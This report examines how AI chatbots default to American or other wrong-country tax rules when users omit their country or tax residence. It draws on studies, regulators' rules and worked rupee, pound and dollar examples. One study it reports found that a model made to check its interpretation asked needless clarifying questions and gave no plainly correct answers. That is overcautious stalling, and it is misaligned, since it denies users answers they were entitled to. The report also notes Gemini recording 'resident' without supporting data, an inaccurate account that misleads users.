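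Yadav and colleagues call this "frame collapse": a model answers one interpretation of an ambiguous question without checking which one the user meant or stating which one it used. Defaulting to American tax law without saying so also fits the definition when the question doesn't specify a country. The error is hard to catch because the 13.97% figure is real. It appears in the fund's records, so software that checks the answer against them passes it.

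In one experiment, a lookup tool gave the models a single record whose label didn't make clear what the figure measured. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the net inflow into equity funds, meaning the money investors put in minus the money they took out. The record was labelled "growth", and GPT-4.1 reported its figure, about ₹850 billion, as the inflow. That figure was the change in the funds' total value, which also includes market movements. The actual inflow was about ₹293 billion. Three older models gave 96 wrong answers out of 126 when the only figure available wasn't the one the user wanted, and 7 wrong answers when all the candidate figures were present and clearly labelled.

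### Why residence matters when the country is known

Tax residence is a legal status that can differ from a person's current location. India decides it mainly by counting the days a person spends in the country during the tax year, which runs from April to March. Suppose an engineer moved from Pune to Dubai several years ago, kept her Indian mutual funds, and is now a non-resident Indian (NRI). When she visits her parents for two weeks, her phone connects from Pune, but her tax status stays the same. If her brother leaves for Dubai in February, his phone will connect from there, but he would normally still be an Indian resident for that tax year because he has already spent most of it in India.

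India can tax both the engineer and her brother when they sell their Indian funds, so a chatbot can tell from a fund's name which country's law applies to the sale, but not which Indian rule to use. The siblings may write in the same language and give their amounts in rupees, and both could truthfully say "I'm Indian". Yadav and colleagues therefore list jurisdiction and tax status as separate items among 14 things that a financial question can leave open.

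Residence can also make a gain taxable in a second country. If the engineer had moved to Britain instead, she might owe British tax on the same gain, and a tax treaty might reduce what she pays in one of the two countries. An answer limited to Indian law would then be correct but incomplete. The TIFIN test did not cover treaties.

### What a non-resident receives from a sale

In one of the test's two cases, an NRI put ₹500,000 into HDFC Corporate Bond, a debt fund, in January 2025. By 30 September 2026 her holding was worth ₹552,835, and she wanted to know how much she would get if she sold it. For debt-fund units bought since April 2023, India taxes the gain at the investor's ordinary income tax rate, however long she has held them. If she is a non-resident, 30% of the gain, plus a 4% levy on that tax, comes off before the money reaches her bank:

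*₹552,835 − (₹52,835 × 30% × 1.04) = ₹536,350*

Indians would write this amount as Rs. 5,36,350. A resident would receive the full ₹552,835, so a model that assumes the investor is a resident overstates the payment by ₹16,484, nearly a third of her gain.

The resident still has to pay tax on the gain later, also ₹16,484 if her income puts her in the 30% bracket. The NRI's final tax bill may be lower than the amount withheld, and she can then claim back the difference. The mistake therefore affects how much money arrives in her account, which matters a good deal if she needs the full ₹552,835 for a payment the following week.

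An answer based on US tax rules would instead treat a 20-month holding as long-term and probably apply the 15% rate. The resulting tax of about ₹7,925 is less than half of what an Indian resident in the 30% bracket owes. Specifying that the question is about India should prevent this error, but it wouldn't tell the chatbot to deduct the non-resident's withholding tax.

### How the models handled the investor's facts

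The models in this study were agents that could call software tools to look up the investor's profile, her holdings and the fund's price. When residence was deleted from the profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that her residence was missing. In the 15 runs where it read the profile, it also entered "resident" in a residence field, although nothing in the data supported this.

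When the profile contained the deciding fact, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked it up in only 2 of 10 runs without prompting, and in 1 of 10 when a tool's description mentioned the fact. When the researchers required facts from the profile as an input to a tool or on a one-line checklist, the model fetched the deciding fact in all 10 runs. If the requirement named that fact, the model also answered correctly every time.

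Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved the investor's non-resident status in 15 runs, but in 14 of them it still repeated the resident's figure, which came from a calculation tool with no input for residence. GPT-4.1 gave the correct 30% withholding rate when the researchers asked for it directly, yet it quoted the payment before tax in all 10 runs. It deducted the tax only when the question explicitly asked for the amount after tax.

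The second case involved an Indian resident who was selling an equity fund at a gain of ₹266,118. She had already made ₹60,000 on shares that year, which used up part of her ₹125,000 exemption and left her with ₹65,000:

*(₹266,118 − ₹65,000) × 12.5% × 1.04 = ₹26,145*

GPT-4.1's training data ended before the Budget of July 2024, which raised the tax rate on these gains from 10% to 12.5% and the exemption from ₹100,000 to ₹125,000. The model consistently used the old rule. The table shows how each mistake changes the answer.

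| Case | Correct figure | Mistake | Figure with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-resident sells a debt fund: payment to her bank | ₹536,350 | Treats her as a resident | ₹552,835 |
| Resident sells an equity fund: tax due | ₹26,145 | Uses the rule from before July 2024 | ₹23,516 |
| Resident sells an equity fund: tax due | ₹26,145 | Ignores her earlier gains | ₹18,345 |

Even when given the investor's facts, GPT-4.1 used the outdated rule in 5 of 5 runs. When the researchers also added the current rule to the prompt, it was right in 5 of 5. But when they gave it a tool that calculated the tax under the old rule, it repeated the tool's figure in 5 of 5. A tool can therefore keep an expired rule in use, and its figure may look more trustworthy than one the model calculated itself.

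Outdated Indian rules also appear in everyday chatbot use. In Financial Express' *The Real Cost of Letting a Chatbot Calculate Your Tax Return*, the founder of the tax-filing company ClearTax describes an engineer whose chatbot used a disclosure limit that had changed months earlier. The engineer knew the new limit and spent six hours rechecking the whole return. Another taxpayer's chatbot applied the previous year's tax bands to his salary. A non-resident Indian got three different calculations from the same chatbot across three prompts. These are anecdotes from internet forums, chosen by someone who sells an alternative, and none involves American rules.

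The TIFIN results don't show how common such errors are either, because Yadav and colleagues picked Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 for having failed in earlier trials and tested them on only two cases. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the deciding fact without being told to and answered both cases correctly in all 20 final runs. With so few runs, their failure rate on these two cases could still be as high as 16%.

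In those 20 runs, the user's residence was available in a profile. A general chatbot usually has no profile to check and would have to ask the user. The runs with residence deleted are closer to that situation, but they tested only Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it isn't clear whether the newer models would have asked.

### A check that asked too often

The researchers also tried to prevent frame collapse by instructing the model to state, before answering, what the question asked for and what each figure in its data measured. They tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, using the unclear records from the earlier experiment. The results below are out of 53 answers.

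| Result | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 38 | 9 |
| Question back to the user | 1 | 33 |
| Plainly correct answer | 11 | 0 |
| Appropriate response, including a justified question | 12 | 29 |

The check prevented most of the wrong answers, mainly by making the model ask a question instead, but it also eliminated all 11 plainly correct answers. The model asked a question in 21 of 53 cases where clearly labelled data made one unnecessary.

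Whether this check is worthwhile depends on how bad a needless question is compared with a wrong answer. The researchers calculated that the check was the best policy only if a needless question was between half as bad and about as bad as a wrong answer. If it was less than half as bad, always asking worked better. For someone about to sell an investment, one extra question is surely a much smaller problem than a wrong tax figure. A question about residence may also be more useful than many of those in this test, because most people can say where they are tax resident, but few know what a field in a fund database measures.

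Having a second model review the answers helped with only part of the problem. GPT-6.1 Sol, given the data and a description of every field, identified 40 of the 44 answers that had put the user's label on the wrong figure. But it passed 42 of the 52 answers that had picked one reading of a vague question without saying so, because those answers did respond to the question as asked. A reviewer could pass an answer that applies US rules to a question about "tax on shares" for the same reason. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a reviewer would need instructions to reject answers that don't state their interpretation, but they did not test such instructions.

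### What SEBI holds firms responsible for

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the country's investment markets, made firms answerable for their AI tools in February 2025. Under regulation 16C of its *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Intermediaries) Regulations, 2008*, a regulated firm that uses AI to run its business or serve investors is "solely responsible" for the security of investors' data, the output it relies on and complying with the law. This applies however little the firm uses AI, and whether it built or bought the tool.

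If a fund company builds a customer chatbot on GPT-4.1 and the chatbot tells an NRI that she will receive ₹552,835, the fund company is responsible for that answer and can't pass the blame to OpenAI. The same would be true if the chatbot had applied American tax. The example is realistic because SEBI's *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*, a memorandum to its board, lists customer service by email, WhatsApp and chatbot among the ways mutual funds use AI.

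The rule covers firms registered with SEBI under section 12 of its founding Act, along with the managers of mutual funds and some other investment funds. It doesn't cover general chatbots, and an AI company doesn't fall under it merely because an Indian investor asks its chatbot about a fund. But a registered adviser who passes ChatGPT's answer on to a client is responsible for it. The rule is unlikely to help someone who uses a chatbot to prepare an ordinary tax return, since SEBI regulates investment markets, not tax filing.

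If a firm breaks the rule, SEBI can censure it or suspend or cancel its registration. Regulation 16C doesn't itself provide compensation for the investor or set a standard of accuracy. It also doesn't require a chatbot to ask about tax residence, so firms have to work out for themselves how to avoid the mistake.

Many investors may never deal with a firm that the rule covers. India had only about 1,000 registered investment advisers in March 2026, according to The Tribune's *SEBI chief flags decline in registered investment advisers* (2026). General chatbots are free or nearly free, and the same article reports that SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said many investors preferred free recommendations to paid advice.

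SEBI was still preparing more detailed guidelines on 21 November 2026, according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026). Prokerala's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026) reports that Pandey promised them "soon" in mid-November, following a consultation that began in June 2025. They are to include mandatory disclosures and human supervision of critical decisions.

### No direct test of American answers to Indian users

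No published study appears to have measured how often chatbots give American financial rules to people in India. Wang and Suresh had no separate label for India. With no added system prompt, only five of the 420 English answers were about any single country or region other than the United States or China. *WildSEEK* might miss an American answer to a question that mentions rupees, just as it might with a question that mentions the NHS.

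*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) uses invented Indian people to test whether models' financial advice differs by social group, including caste and sex, but it doesn't test whether a model recognises that a user is in India.

*From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) uses the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 3,805 volunteers in India and 2,499 in the United States, collected from August to October 2025. About half of the volunteers had discussed money. The researchers classified what people wanted, such as information or a comparison of products, but didn't check whether the answers used Indian rules.

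These histories suggest that many Indian users could be exposed to the American default. The Indian volunteers wrote about 766,000 prompts, and the researchers translated only 144,000 messages from other languages. Most of the prompts were therefore in English, the language in which models favoured the United States in the Brown audit. But the volunteers weren't typical of India, since 89% were aged 18 to 34 and more than three-quarters were men. Many of their questions may also have mentioned rupees or an Indian fund, which could have indicated that the user was in India.

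Researchers could test this directly by taking financial questions from such histories that give no clue to the user's country and putting them to current models. They would record how many answers used American rules, how many used Indian rules and how often the model asked which country the user was in. They would also need to know each user's tax residence, because an answer based on Indian law could still give an NRI the figure that applies to residents.

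## Australia and Europe: guessing the country from connection, currency and language

A chatbot can sometimes guess a user's country from their internet connection. Researchers for Surfshark's *Harvesting or helping?* (2026) connected to three chatbots through a server in Australia and asked about tax returns without naming a country. ChatGPT opened with phrases such as "If you're in Australia" and gave Australian tax details. Gemini gave details for Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom. xAI's Grok answered for the United States.

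Surfshark sells VPNs (virtual private networks), which send a user's traffic through a server elsewhere so that websites receive the server's internet address (IP address) instead of the user's. Its researchers ran the test on 12 March 2026, in English and without signing in. They opened each new chat with "tax return", "help me with my tax return" or "how can you help me with my tax return?", then typed only "yes" when the chatbot suggested something and "no" when it asked for personal information. They used all three prompts on each of three chatbots and analysed only the first attempt at each of the nine conversations, although Surfshark notes that the same prompt can get different replies.

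The prompts contained no clue to the country, so ChatGPT almost certainly inferred Australia from the server's address. Nine conversations are too few to show how often it does this, and Surfshark reports no comparison with a server in another country. Grok also had an Australian connection but answered for the United States, though it offered to adapt its answer if the user gave their country. Surfshark doesn't report whether Grok labelled that first answer as American.

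Surfshark was studying privacy, and it treats ChatGPT's use of location as data collection. The company sells a way to hide one's location, so it has an interest in making this sound worrying. For someone with a tax question, an answer for the country they are connecting from is usually more useful than an American one. The researchers didn't report checking whether the tax details were right.

ChatGPT also kept asking for the user's job and income to estimate a refund. Someone using a VPN could therefore give her real salary and get an estimate based on the wrong country's tax law. When a user refused to give Gemini any figures, it offered a "cheat sheet" for the financial year ending 30 June 2026. That is the Australian tax year, so Gemini was evidently answering for Australia by then.

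### What location data the apps use

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describe how they use location in *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and *Does Claude use my location?*, respectively. Microsoft has a privacy FAQ for Copilot that covers the app before its August 2026 update. *Can Duck.ai know which city I’m in?*, from the privacy-focused search company DuckDuckGo, explains the location setting in Duck.ai, a service that passes questions to other companies' models.

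| App | Approximate location | Other possible clues |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Country, state or city from the IP address, to improve web searches | Device location, if the user allows it; saved memories |
| Gemini, signed in | General area from the IP address, or the home or work address in the user's Google Account | Precise device location, with permission; past chats |
| Claude | City or region from the IP address, for features such as web search; users can switch this off | Location from the mobile app, under the phone's settings |
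| Copilot, before the update | None mentioned in the FAQ | Details remembered from earlier chats |
| Duck.ai | City from the IP address, only if the user switches this on | What the user types |

OpenAI doesn't say on its web search page whether the model also receives a location when it answers without searching, so the same pension question might get a British answer when ChatGPT searches and an American one when it doesn't. During a search, ChatGPT rewrites the user's question into queries for search providers. In OpenAI's example, someone in San Francisco asks for good restaurants nearby and ChatGPT searches for "top restaurants San Francisco". Adding "Australia" to a tax query would similarly help it find the right tax office, but OpenAI's examples all cover topics such as restaurants, news and weather.

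Google always collects location data when people use Gemini, to make the answers more relevant. Google gives the weather and the nearest coffee shop as examples. Gemini's privacy notice applies only to signed-in users, while Google's general privacy policy covers everyone else, including Surfshark's testers.

Anthropic uses IP addresses for two purposes. The first is to support features such as web search. The second, which users can't switch off, is to infer their country or region in order to enforce the company's terms, prevent abuse and decide which features to show. A company can therefore know which country a user is connecting from without passing that information to the model. A user who switches off the first use for privacy reasons also removes a clue that might have kept the model from giving American advice.

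### What a model receives through an API

A developer who builds an app on someone else's model usually decides what information the model gets about the user's location. In Anthropic's *Web search tool*, location is an optional setting that can include a city, region, country or time zone. The sample code sets it to San Francisco, so a developer who copied it unchanged would place every user in California.

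The location setting affects search results, but Claude doesn't search for every question. According to Anthropic, it searches for things that change, such as current rates, and answers directly when it can rely on "stable knowledge". A question about this year's contribution limit should lead to a search, but "Is mortgage interest tax-deductible?" might not, because it sounds like a question about a settled rule. If Claude doesn't search, the location setting may make no difference. Duck.ai avoids this problem by putting the city in the instructions it sends to the model.

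In the OpenAI forum case, *Models are told the user is in the USA*, the developer who complained about an American default also checked the data that OpenAI's server returned, and reported that the server had set the search tool's country to the US. The complaint was therefore based on more than GPT-5.5's description of its own instructions. The developer found a workaround by looking at what OpenAI's test page, the playground, sends to the server. Researchers who used the playground could therefore get different answers from those who wrote their own code, even with the same model and question.

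### How far the audits apply to consumer apps

Neither the Brown audit nor *WildSEEK* told the models where a user was. Their rates of American answers may therefore be too high for people outside the United States who use an app that supplies a location. The size of the difference depends on how often the model receives the location and how often it acts on it:

*American share with location = American share without it × (1 − share of questions with a location × share of those where the model follows it)*

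In the Brown audit, about 24% of the English answers were American with no added prompt. If an app supplied a location for half of such questions, and the model followed it four times out of five, the share would fall to about 14%. No one has published how often apps supply a location or how often models follow it, so the example shows only the direction of the effect. It also assumes that the app supplies a location as often for questions that would otherwise get American answers as for other questions.

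Consumer tests suggest that chatbot apps still default to American answers. ChatGPT and Gemini gave Which? an American insurance rule, and Grok responded similarly to Surfshark's tax questions. A wrong location can also lead to more American answers, as in the forum case.

A direct comparison would be simple to run. Researchers could ask the same model the same tax questions through its app, using IP addresses in several countries, and through an API with no location data. They would have to repeat each question many times and record whether the model searched the web.

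### Travellers, commuters and company networks

An IP address shows roughly where a connection enters the internet. Google describes these addresses as "roughly based on geography". That is usually enough to identify the country, but it doesn't reveal where someone is tax resident, as with the engineer visiting her parents in Pune.

An employee in Sydney may have an IP address that places her in Chicago because her company sends its traffic through an American office. Someone who lives in France and works in Geneva might connect from both countries on the same day, and both countries' rules may matter to her. The IP address is more useful for people who have moved abroad permanently, since their new country normally taxes them, but a chatbot can't tell from it that an American in Berlin also has to file a US return.

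Guessing a user's country from their IP address fails for a minority of users. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people asking about tax from British IP addresses, 50 might be visitors or VPN users who pay tax elsewhere. A chatbot that always assumed Britain would mislead those 50, while one that always assumed the United States would mislead nearly everyone. Almost any realistic figures would favour using the address. The main drawback is that the mistakes affect people with ties to more than one country, whose tax questions are often the hardest.

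### Dollar signs and euro signs

A dollar sign could equally mean Australian, Canadian or New Zealand money. It may bias a model towards the United States if most of the financial text it learned from is American. Writing "A$" or "NZ$" removes the ambiguity, but people rarely do that when they mention their own salary.

Suppose a New Zealander who earns $90,000 asks how much she can contribute to her workplace retirement account. A chatbot that assumed she was American would give the 401(k) limit of $24,500. KiwiSaver, New Zealand's equivalent scheme, uses percentages of pay instead of a dollar cap. The default employee rate rose to 3.5% in April 2026, according to Become Wealth's *Can You Use ChatGPT for Financial Advice in New Zealand?*, so her default contribution would be $3,150 a year. She couldn't tell from the $24,500 figure alone that it belongs to another country's scheme.

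Become Wealth, a financial advice firm, argues that chatbots assume American rules unless users say they live in New Zealand, and that users can't tell this from the answer. It also warns about tax-loss harvesting, or selling investments at a loss to reduce the tax on other gains. American guides often recommend this, but it is of little use in New Zealand, which has no general capital gains tax.

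These examples are useful, but the firm's general claim is an opinion. The article reports no test, and it ends by inviting readers to bring their AI-generated plans to one of the firm's advisers. The claim that nothing will reveal the assumption is also too strong, since ChatGPT's answers to Surfshark's testers named the country it had assumed. The article also describes chatbots getting New Zealand's own rules wrong, such as by giving the old KiwiSaver rate of 3% or explaining how to apply for a first-home grant that closed in May 2024.

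A euro sign makes an American answer unlikely to fit, but it doesn't show which country the user is in. More than 20 countries use the euro, and each has its own income tax and pension rules. A chatbot that inferred "Europe" from the sign and described an average European system would not help the user fill in a tax return. Many questions also don't mention a currency, because people write "80k" or ask only for a percentage.

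### German in three countries, English in Ireland

In the Brown audit, language strongly affected which country the chatbots assumed. Most European languages narrow down the country more than English does, but several are still spoken in countries with different tax systems.

German is an official language in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Germany taxes most private investors' gains on shares at 25% plus a surcharge, Austria taxes them at 27.5%, and Switzerland generally doesn't tax them. If a chatbot assumes that a German-speaking user lives in Germany, it will give an Austrian investor a rate close enough to the right one that they may not notice the error, and it will tell a Swiss investor to expect a large tax bill when they usually owe nothing.

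Spelling and vocabulary can help identify a German speaker's country. Swiss writers use "ss" where Germans and Austrians often write "ß", and Austrians say "Jänner" for January where Germans say "Januar". But a German who moves to Zurich will probably keep her German spelling for years. Account names are much better clues. Someone who mentions "Säule 3a", a Swiss private pension, has effectively named the country, though beginners are the least likely to know these names.

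Writing in English protects Irish users even less from advice meant for another country. Their spelling looks British, so a model that avoids the American default may switch to the British one and recommend an ISA, for which they generally don't qualify. A test that counted only American answers would miss this mistake. A euro sign would help, since Britain doesn't use the euro, and so would an Irish internet address. Surfshark used only an Australian server, so its test doesn't show whether the apps would have recognised a user in Dublin or Vienna.

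### What earlier chats reveal

Many chatbots can remember details from earlier conversations. OpenAI says that if a user has told ChatGPT she lives in San Francisco, it may add the city to later searches. Google may use past chats to personalise Gemini's answers when memory is switched on. Microsoft switches on personalisation by default for signed-in Copilot users in most countries. It says Copilot doesn't remember "demographic or other sensitive data", but doesn't specify in its FAQ whether that includes the country where someone lives.

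Memory is probably the best of these signals when the user has stated her tax residence and it hasn't changed. It is less reliable when the model has to work out the country from a passing remark, as in some of *LUCid*'s tests.

A remembered fact can also become outdated. Someone who moved from Melbourne to Dublin in June may still get Australian answers in December, even though her internet address has changed. Other past conversations may have nothing to do with the user's own taxes, such as those about her brother's Canadian tax return or a trip to Florida. People who haven't signed in, or who use a temporary chat, generally start without this history.

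### An Australian in London

Suppose an Australian engineer is in London for two months, working remotely for her employer in Brisbane. She is still an Australian tax resident. In December 2026 she asks a chatbot, "How much can I put into my pension this year?"

At home she would have written "super", short for superannuation, which would have identified her country as Australia. In London she writes "pension", as her British colleagues do, and nothing else in her English distinguishes her from them. Her internet address points to London, and she mentions no currency. If she uses Gemini, the home address in her Google Account may point to Brisbane while her connection points to London. In explaining its location data, Google doesn't say which takes priority. If she has discussed her superannuation with ChatGPT before, it might have a saved memory of that conversation.

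If her employer contributes A$15,000 in the Australian tax year ending 30 June 2027, and she has no unused allowance from earlier years, she has A$17,500 left under the Australian limit. The table shows what happens if she treats other countries' limits as her own.

| Rules in the answer | Limit she reads | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | A$32,500, including her employer's share | She adds A$17,500 and reaches the limit exactly |
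| American, for a 401(k) | $24,500 from the employee alone | She adds A$24,500 and exceeds the limit by A$7,000 |
| American, for an IRA | $7,500 | She adds A$7,500 and leaves A$10,000 unused |
| British | £60,000, including her employer's share | She notices the pound sign, or converts a limit far above her own |

Both answers are wrong for her, but the pound sign in the British one gives her a reason to question it. The 401(k) answer is more dangerous because it uses a familiar dollar sign and a believable amount. The 401(k) limit also leaves out her employer's contributions. A chatbot that used her London address would give her the British limit instead.

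OpenAI advises users who get local results from the wrong area to include their city, neighbourhood or postal code in the question. That works for restaurants, but if the engineer adds "London", she makes a British answer more likely. She needs to say that she is an Australian tax resident and is asking about her superannuation.

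## Asking for the country, stating an assumption or comparing countries

The engineer in London could avoid a wrong answer by adding a sentence about her tax residence, but people who ask chatbots about money tend to write very little. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a language model, assuming it knew nothing about them, and then request advice on spending and investing. Among the 952 people who passed checks for vague or AI-written responses, the descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount. The requests for advice averaged 27 words each. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, gives a typical one: "Where should I invest starting with $50 and consistently adding $25 a month after?"

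GPT-5.2 filled many of the gaps with American products. One 25-year-old participant gave an income, rent and savings but no country. When the researchers sent a version of this prompt with a somewhat lower income and much smaller savings, the model recommended putting long-term money into a 401(k) or Roth IRA first. Treasury bills, notes or bonds appeared in 40% of its answers but only 1% of the prompts. These recommendations suited the participants, who were all from the United States, but a Canadian who wrote the same words might have got the same advice. Americans may also have less reason than others to say where they live.

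The researchers also wrote their own, fuller prompt, which told the model to assume that current US tax law and Social Security rules would not change. GPT-5.2's advice then relied less on rules of thumb. The prompt also supplied many other facts, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from naming the country. Choukhmane told Vereckey that the real challenge is to make AI advice work for people who don't write perfect prompts. Four proposals try to do this for prompts that don't name the user's country.

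### Four replies to the same question

Suppose someone asks, "How much can I put in my retirement account this year?" Americans say "retirement account" where the British would usually say "pension", so guessing the United States isn't unreasonable, but a Canadian might use the phrase too. The table shows how a chatbot could reply under each proposal, using the limits for 2026.

| Proposal | Reply | For a saver in Toronto | For a saver in Dublin |
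|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | "Which country do you pay tax in, and what kind of account is it?" | She replies, then gets the Canadian limit | She replies, then gets the Irish limit |
| State the assumption | "For US taxpayers: $24,500 in a 401(k) or $7,500 in an IRA, and more from age 50. If you pay tax elsewhere, tell me where." | She has to notice the label and write again | She has to notice the label and write again |
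| Compare countries | "US: $24,500 in a 401(k) or $7,500 in an IRA. UK: £60,000 across all pensions. Canada: 18% of last year's earnings up to C$33,810, plus unused room. Australia: A$32,500." | She finds her limit in the list | She learns only that limits differ |
| Infer the country and invite a correction | "You seem to be in Canada, where the RRSP limit is 18% of last year's earnings, up to C$33,810, plus unused room. If you pay tax elsewhere, tell me where." | She gets her limit at once | She has to correct the guess |

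Wang and Suresh argue for asking first because otherwise the user has to detect the mismatch, and the people who know a country's institutions least are the most exposed. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RealFin*, compare this to professional practice, where an adviser who lacks a necessary fact should hold back until the client supplies it. In the same question, the chatbot can also ask which account the user means, an advantage the other replies lack. Even an American can't use the answer "$24,500 or $7,500" without knowing which account is meant.

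Stating an assumption gives users in the assumed country a complete answer immediately and warns everyone else. Wang and Suresh accept this approach if the reply begins by naming the country. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published guidance for its models, supports both asking questions and stating assumptions. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version, listed asking clarifying questions among the default behaviours. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, lists the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" from a later version.

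OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also distinguishes misunderstanding what the user wants from understanding the task but making a mistake in carrying it out. This is close to the difference between answering for the wrong country and getting the right country's rules wrong. The spec's remedies for misunderstandings include clarifying questions, and those for mistakes in execution include avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty.

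These instructions may not have much force in practice. They are guidelines, which have the lowest authority in the Model Spec, so developers and cues in the conversation can override them. An app developer who tells the model to give only one answer might therefore discourage it from asking for the user's country. In the Brown audit, that instruction roughly tripled the share of American answers. OpenAI also acknowledged in October 2025 that the models in its products did not yet fully follow the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still described it as the company's "formal framework for model behavior".

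A chatbot can compare countries without waiting for the user's reply or guessing where she lives, and the comparison shows her that the country matters. Wang and Suresh would keep it brief, because a long list is hard to read. The four countries in the table already have five limits between them, only some of which include an employer's contributions.

Inferring the country can be the quickest of the four approaches, because most users get their own country's rule without sending another message. The published support for stating the guess is indirect. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended more stocks when they added a label such as "I am a man" to an otherwise identical prompt. Choukhmane told Vereckey that this could reflect a reasonable inference or a bias, and that a model should ideally make such inferences explicit. The same argument applies to countries. In Surfshark's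 test, ChatGPT stated its assumption by beginning with "If you're in Australia". Chatbots need to state the guess because internet addresses are unreliable for travellers and VPN users, and Wang and Suresh reject the user's language as sufficient evidence of her country.

### When a question is worth its cost

"When appropriate" leaves open how often a chatbot should ask. A simple rule compares the expected loss from answering with the cost of the question:

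*ask if: chance that the default is wrong × loss if it is wrong > cost of asking*

If the default country has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and a wrong answer would cost the user £100, the expected loss is £20. Asking is worthwhile if the time and annoyance would bother her less than losing £20.

A user who values her time at £20 an hour loses about 8p if she spends 15 seconds telling a chatbot which country she lives in. On that basis alone, the chatbot should ask even if the chance of a £100 loss is only one in a thousand. But some users will give up when they get a question instead of an answer, and the others will have to keep repeating themselves if the chatbot asks in every conversation. Saving the reply would avoid this, provided the chatbot checks it again if the user moves.

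The loss depends on what the user plans to do. A student who only wants to understand how retirement accounts work would lose nothing. But suppose the saver in Toronto earned C$80,000 last year and has no unused room or workplace pension, so her RRSP limit is C$14,400. If she followed the American 401(k) figure and contributed C$24,500, she would be C$10,100 over the limit. After the C$2,000 margin, Canada would tax the remaining C$8,100 at 1% a month, or C$81 for every month she left it there.

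A stated assumption costs less than a question when the default is right, but it only helps the others if they notice it. Leaving aside the second or two needed to read the label, its expected cost is:

*chance that the default is wrong × [share who miss the label × loss + share who notice it × cost of writing again]*

The next table uses the same one-in-five chance and £100 loss. It assumes that writing again costs as much as answering a question, and that everyone who notices the label writes again.

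| Cost of a question or correction | Silent default | Stated assumption, half notice | Stated assumption, nine in ten notice | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | £20 | £10.20 | £2.36 | £2 |
| £10 | £20 | £11.00 | £3.80 | £10 |
| £25 | £20 | £12.50 | £6.50 | £25 |

In this example, stating the assumed country is always better than assuming it silently. It is also cheaper than asking if enough of the users whose country the chatbot got wrong notice the stated assumption. About 92% of them must notice it if a question costs £2, but 56% is enough if a question costs £10.

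Inferring the country and stating it can be about as good as asking, or better, if the location data is reliable. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 people with British internet addresses paid tax elsewhere, so guessing the UK would be wrong one time in twenty. If a wrong guess costs £100 when the user misses it and £2 when they notice and correct it, stating "for UK taxpayers" would cost an average of £2.55 per person if half of those 50 noticed, and 59p if nine in ten did.

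These calculations treat the chance and the loss as known, but a chatbot would have to estimate both. It would also have to recognise which questions depend on the country. A model that can't will ask too often, as gpt-oss-20b did when Yadav and colleagues made it check its interpretation of fund data. The rule also assumes that the model uses the reply correctly. If it did so only half the time, asking would prevent half of the loss, and the highest reasonable cost of a question in the first example would fall from £20 to £10.

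### Do models ask, and do they use the reply?

*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps with 173 questions about companies' published accounts. Each question had two defensible answers. For example, Meta's 2023 operating income was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for the segment that includes its social media apps. The researchers chose which meaning a simulated user intended and hid it from the model. The model could search the accounts and ask the user yes-or-no questions before answering.

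| Model | Correct with search only | Correct when it could also ask | Correct after four compulsory rounds of questions | Correct when told the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.4% | 20.2% | 1.5% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.3% | 11.6% | Not reported | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35.8% | 28.9% | Not reported | 91.9% |

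The three OpenAI models in the table asked at least one question in 96% to 99% of cases, so reluctance to ask doesn't explain their failures. They usually asked about the right kind of ambiguity but rarely reached the intended answer, even though every model could find it when told what the user meant. In a smaller pilot with newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at 44% with questions and 46% without. Being allowed to ask questions improved results for only five of the study's 16 models.

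This test was harder than asking for a country. A typical question had four or five possible meanings, which take at least two or three yes-or-no questions to tell apart, while "Which country do you pay tax in?" can settle the matter in one reply. People who took the test on 50 of the questions always asked for clarification, but they were right only 30% of the time. The format probably caused many of the failures, so the low scores are weak evidence against asking first, and a model might still use the answer "Canada" correctly.

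The kinds of question the models didn't ask may be more relevant. None asked which accounting policy the user had in mind, for example whether General Electric's "revenues" meant the total of $67.95 billion or the $26.79 billion that the company recorded at a single point in time. Only nine questions had this ambiguity, and the two human annotators didn't ask about the policy either. Still, a model that often asks about one missing fact may never ask about another. In Which?'s tests, the tools asked for a salary before estimating a mortgage but didn't reliably ask for the country.

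In another pilot of 50 questions, telling GPT-5 what kind of ambiguity to look for raised its accuracy from 34% to 46%. Wang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of good clarification. It then asked for clarification in every case, up from 55%, and chose the right topic far more often. A developer of a tax app could similarly tell or train a model to check whether the user has given her country.

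Dai and colleagues tested whether 15 models could recognise that a fact was missing, which is a more basic ability. They collected 1,178 exam-style finance questions in English and Chinese, then made 842 incomplete versions by removing necessary information. Some versions left out the applicable accounting standard or regulatory framework, which is the closest the test comes to leaving out the country. The models had to choose from listed options and couldn't ask questions.

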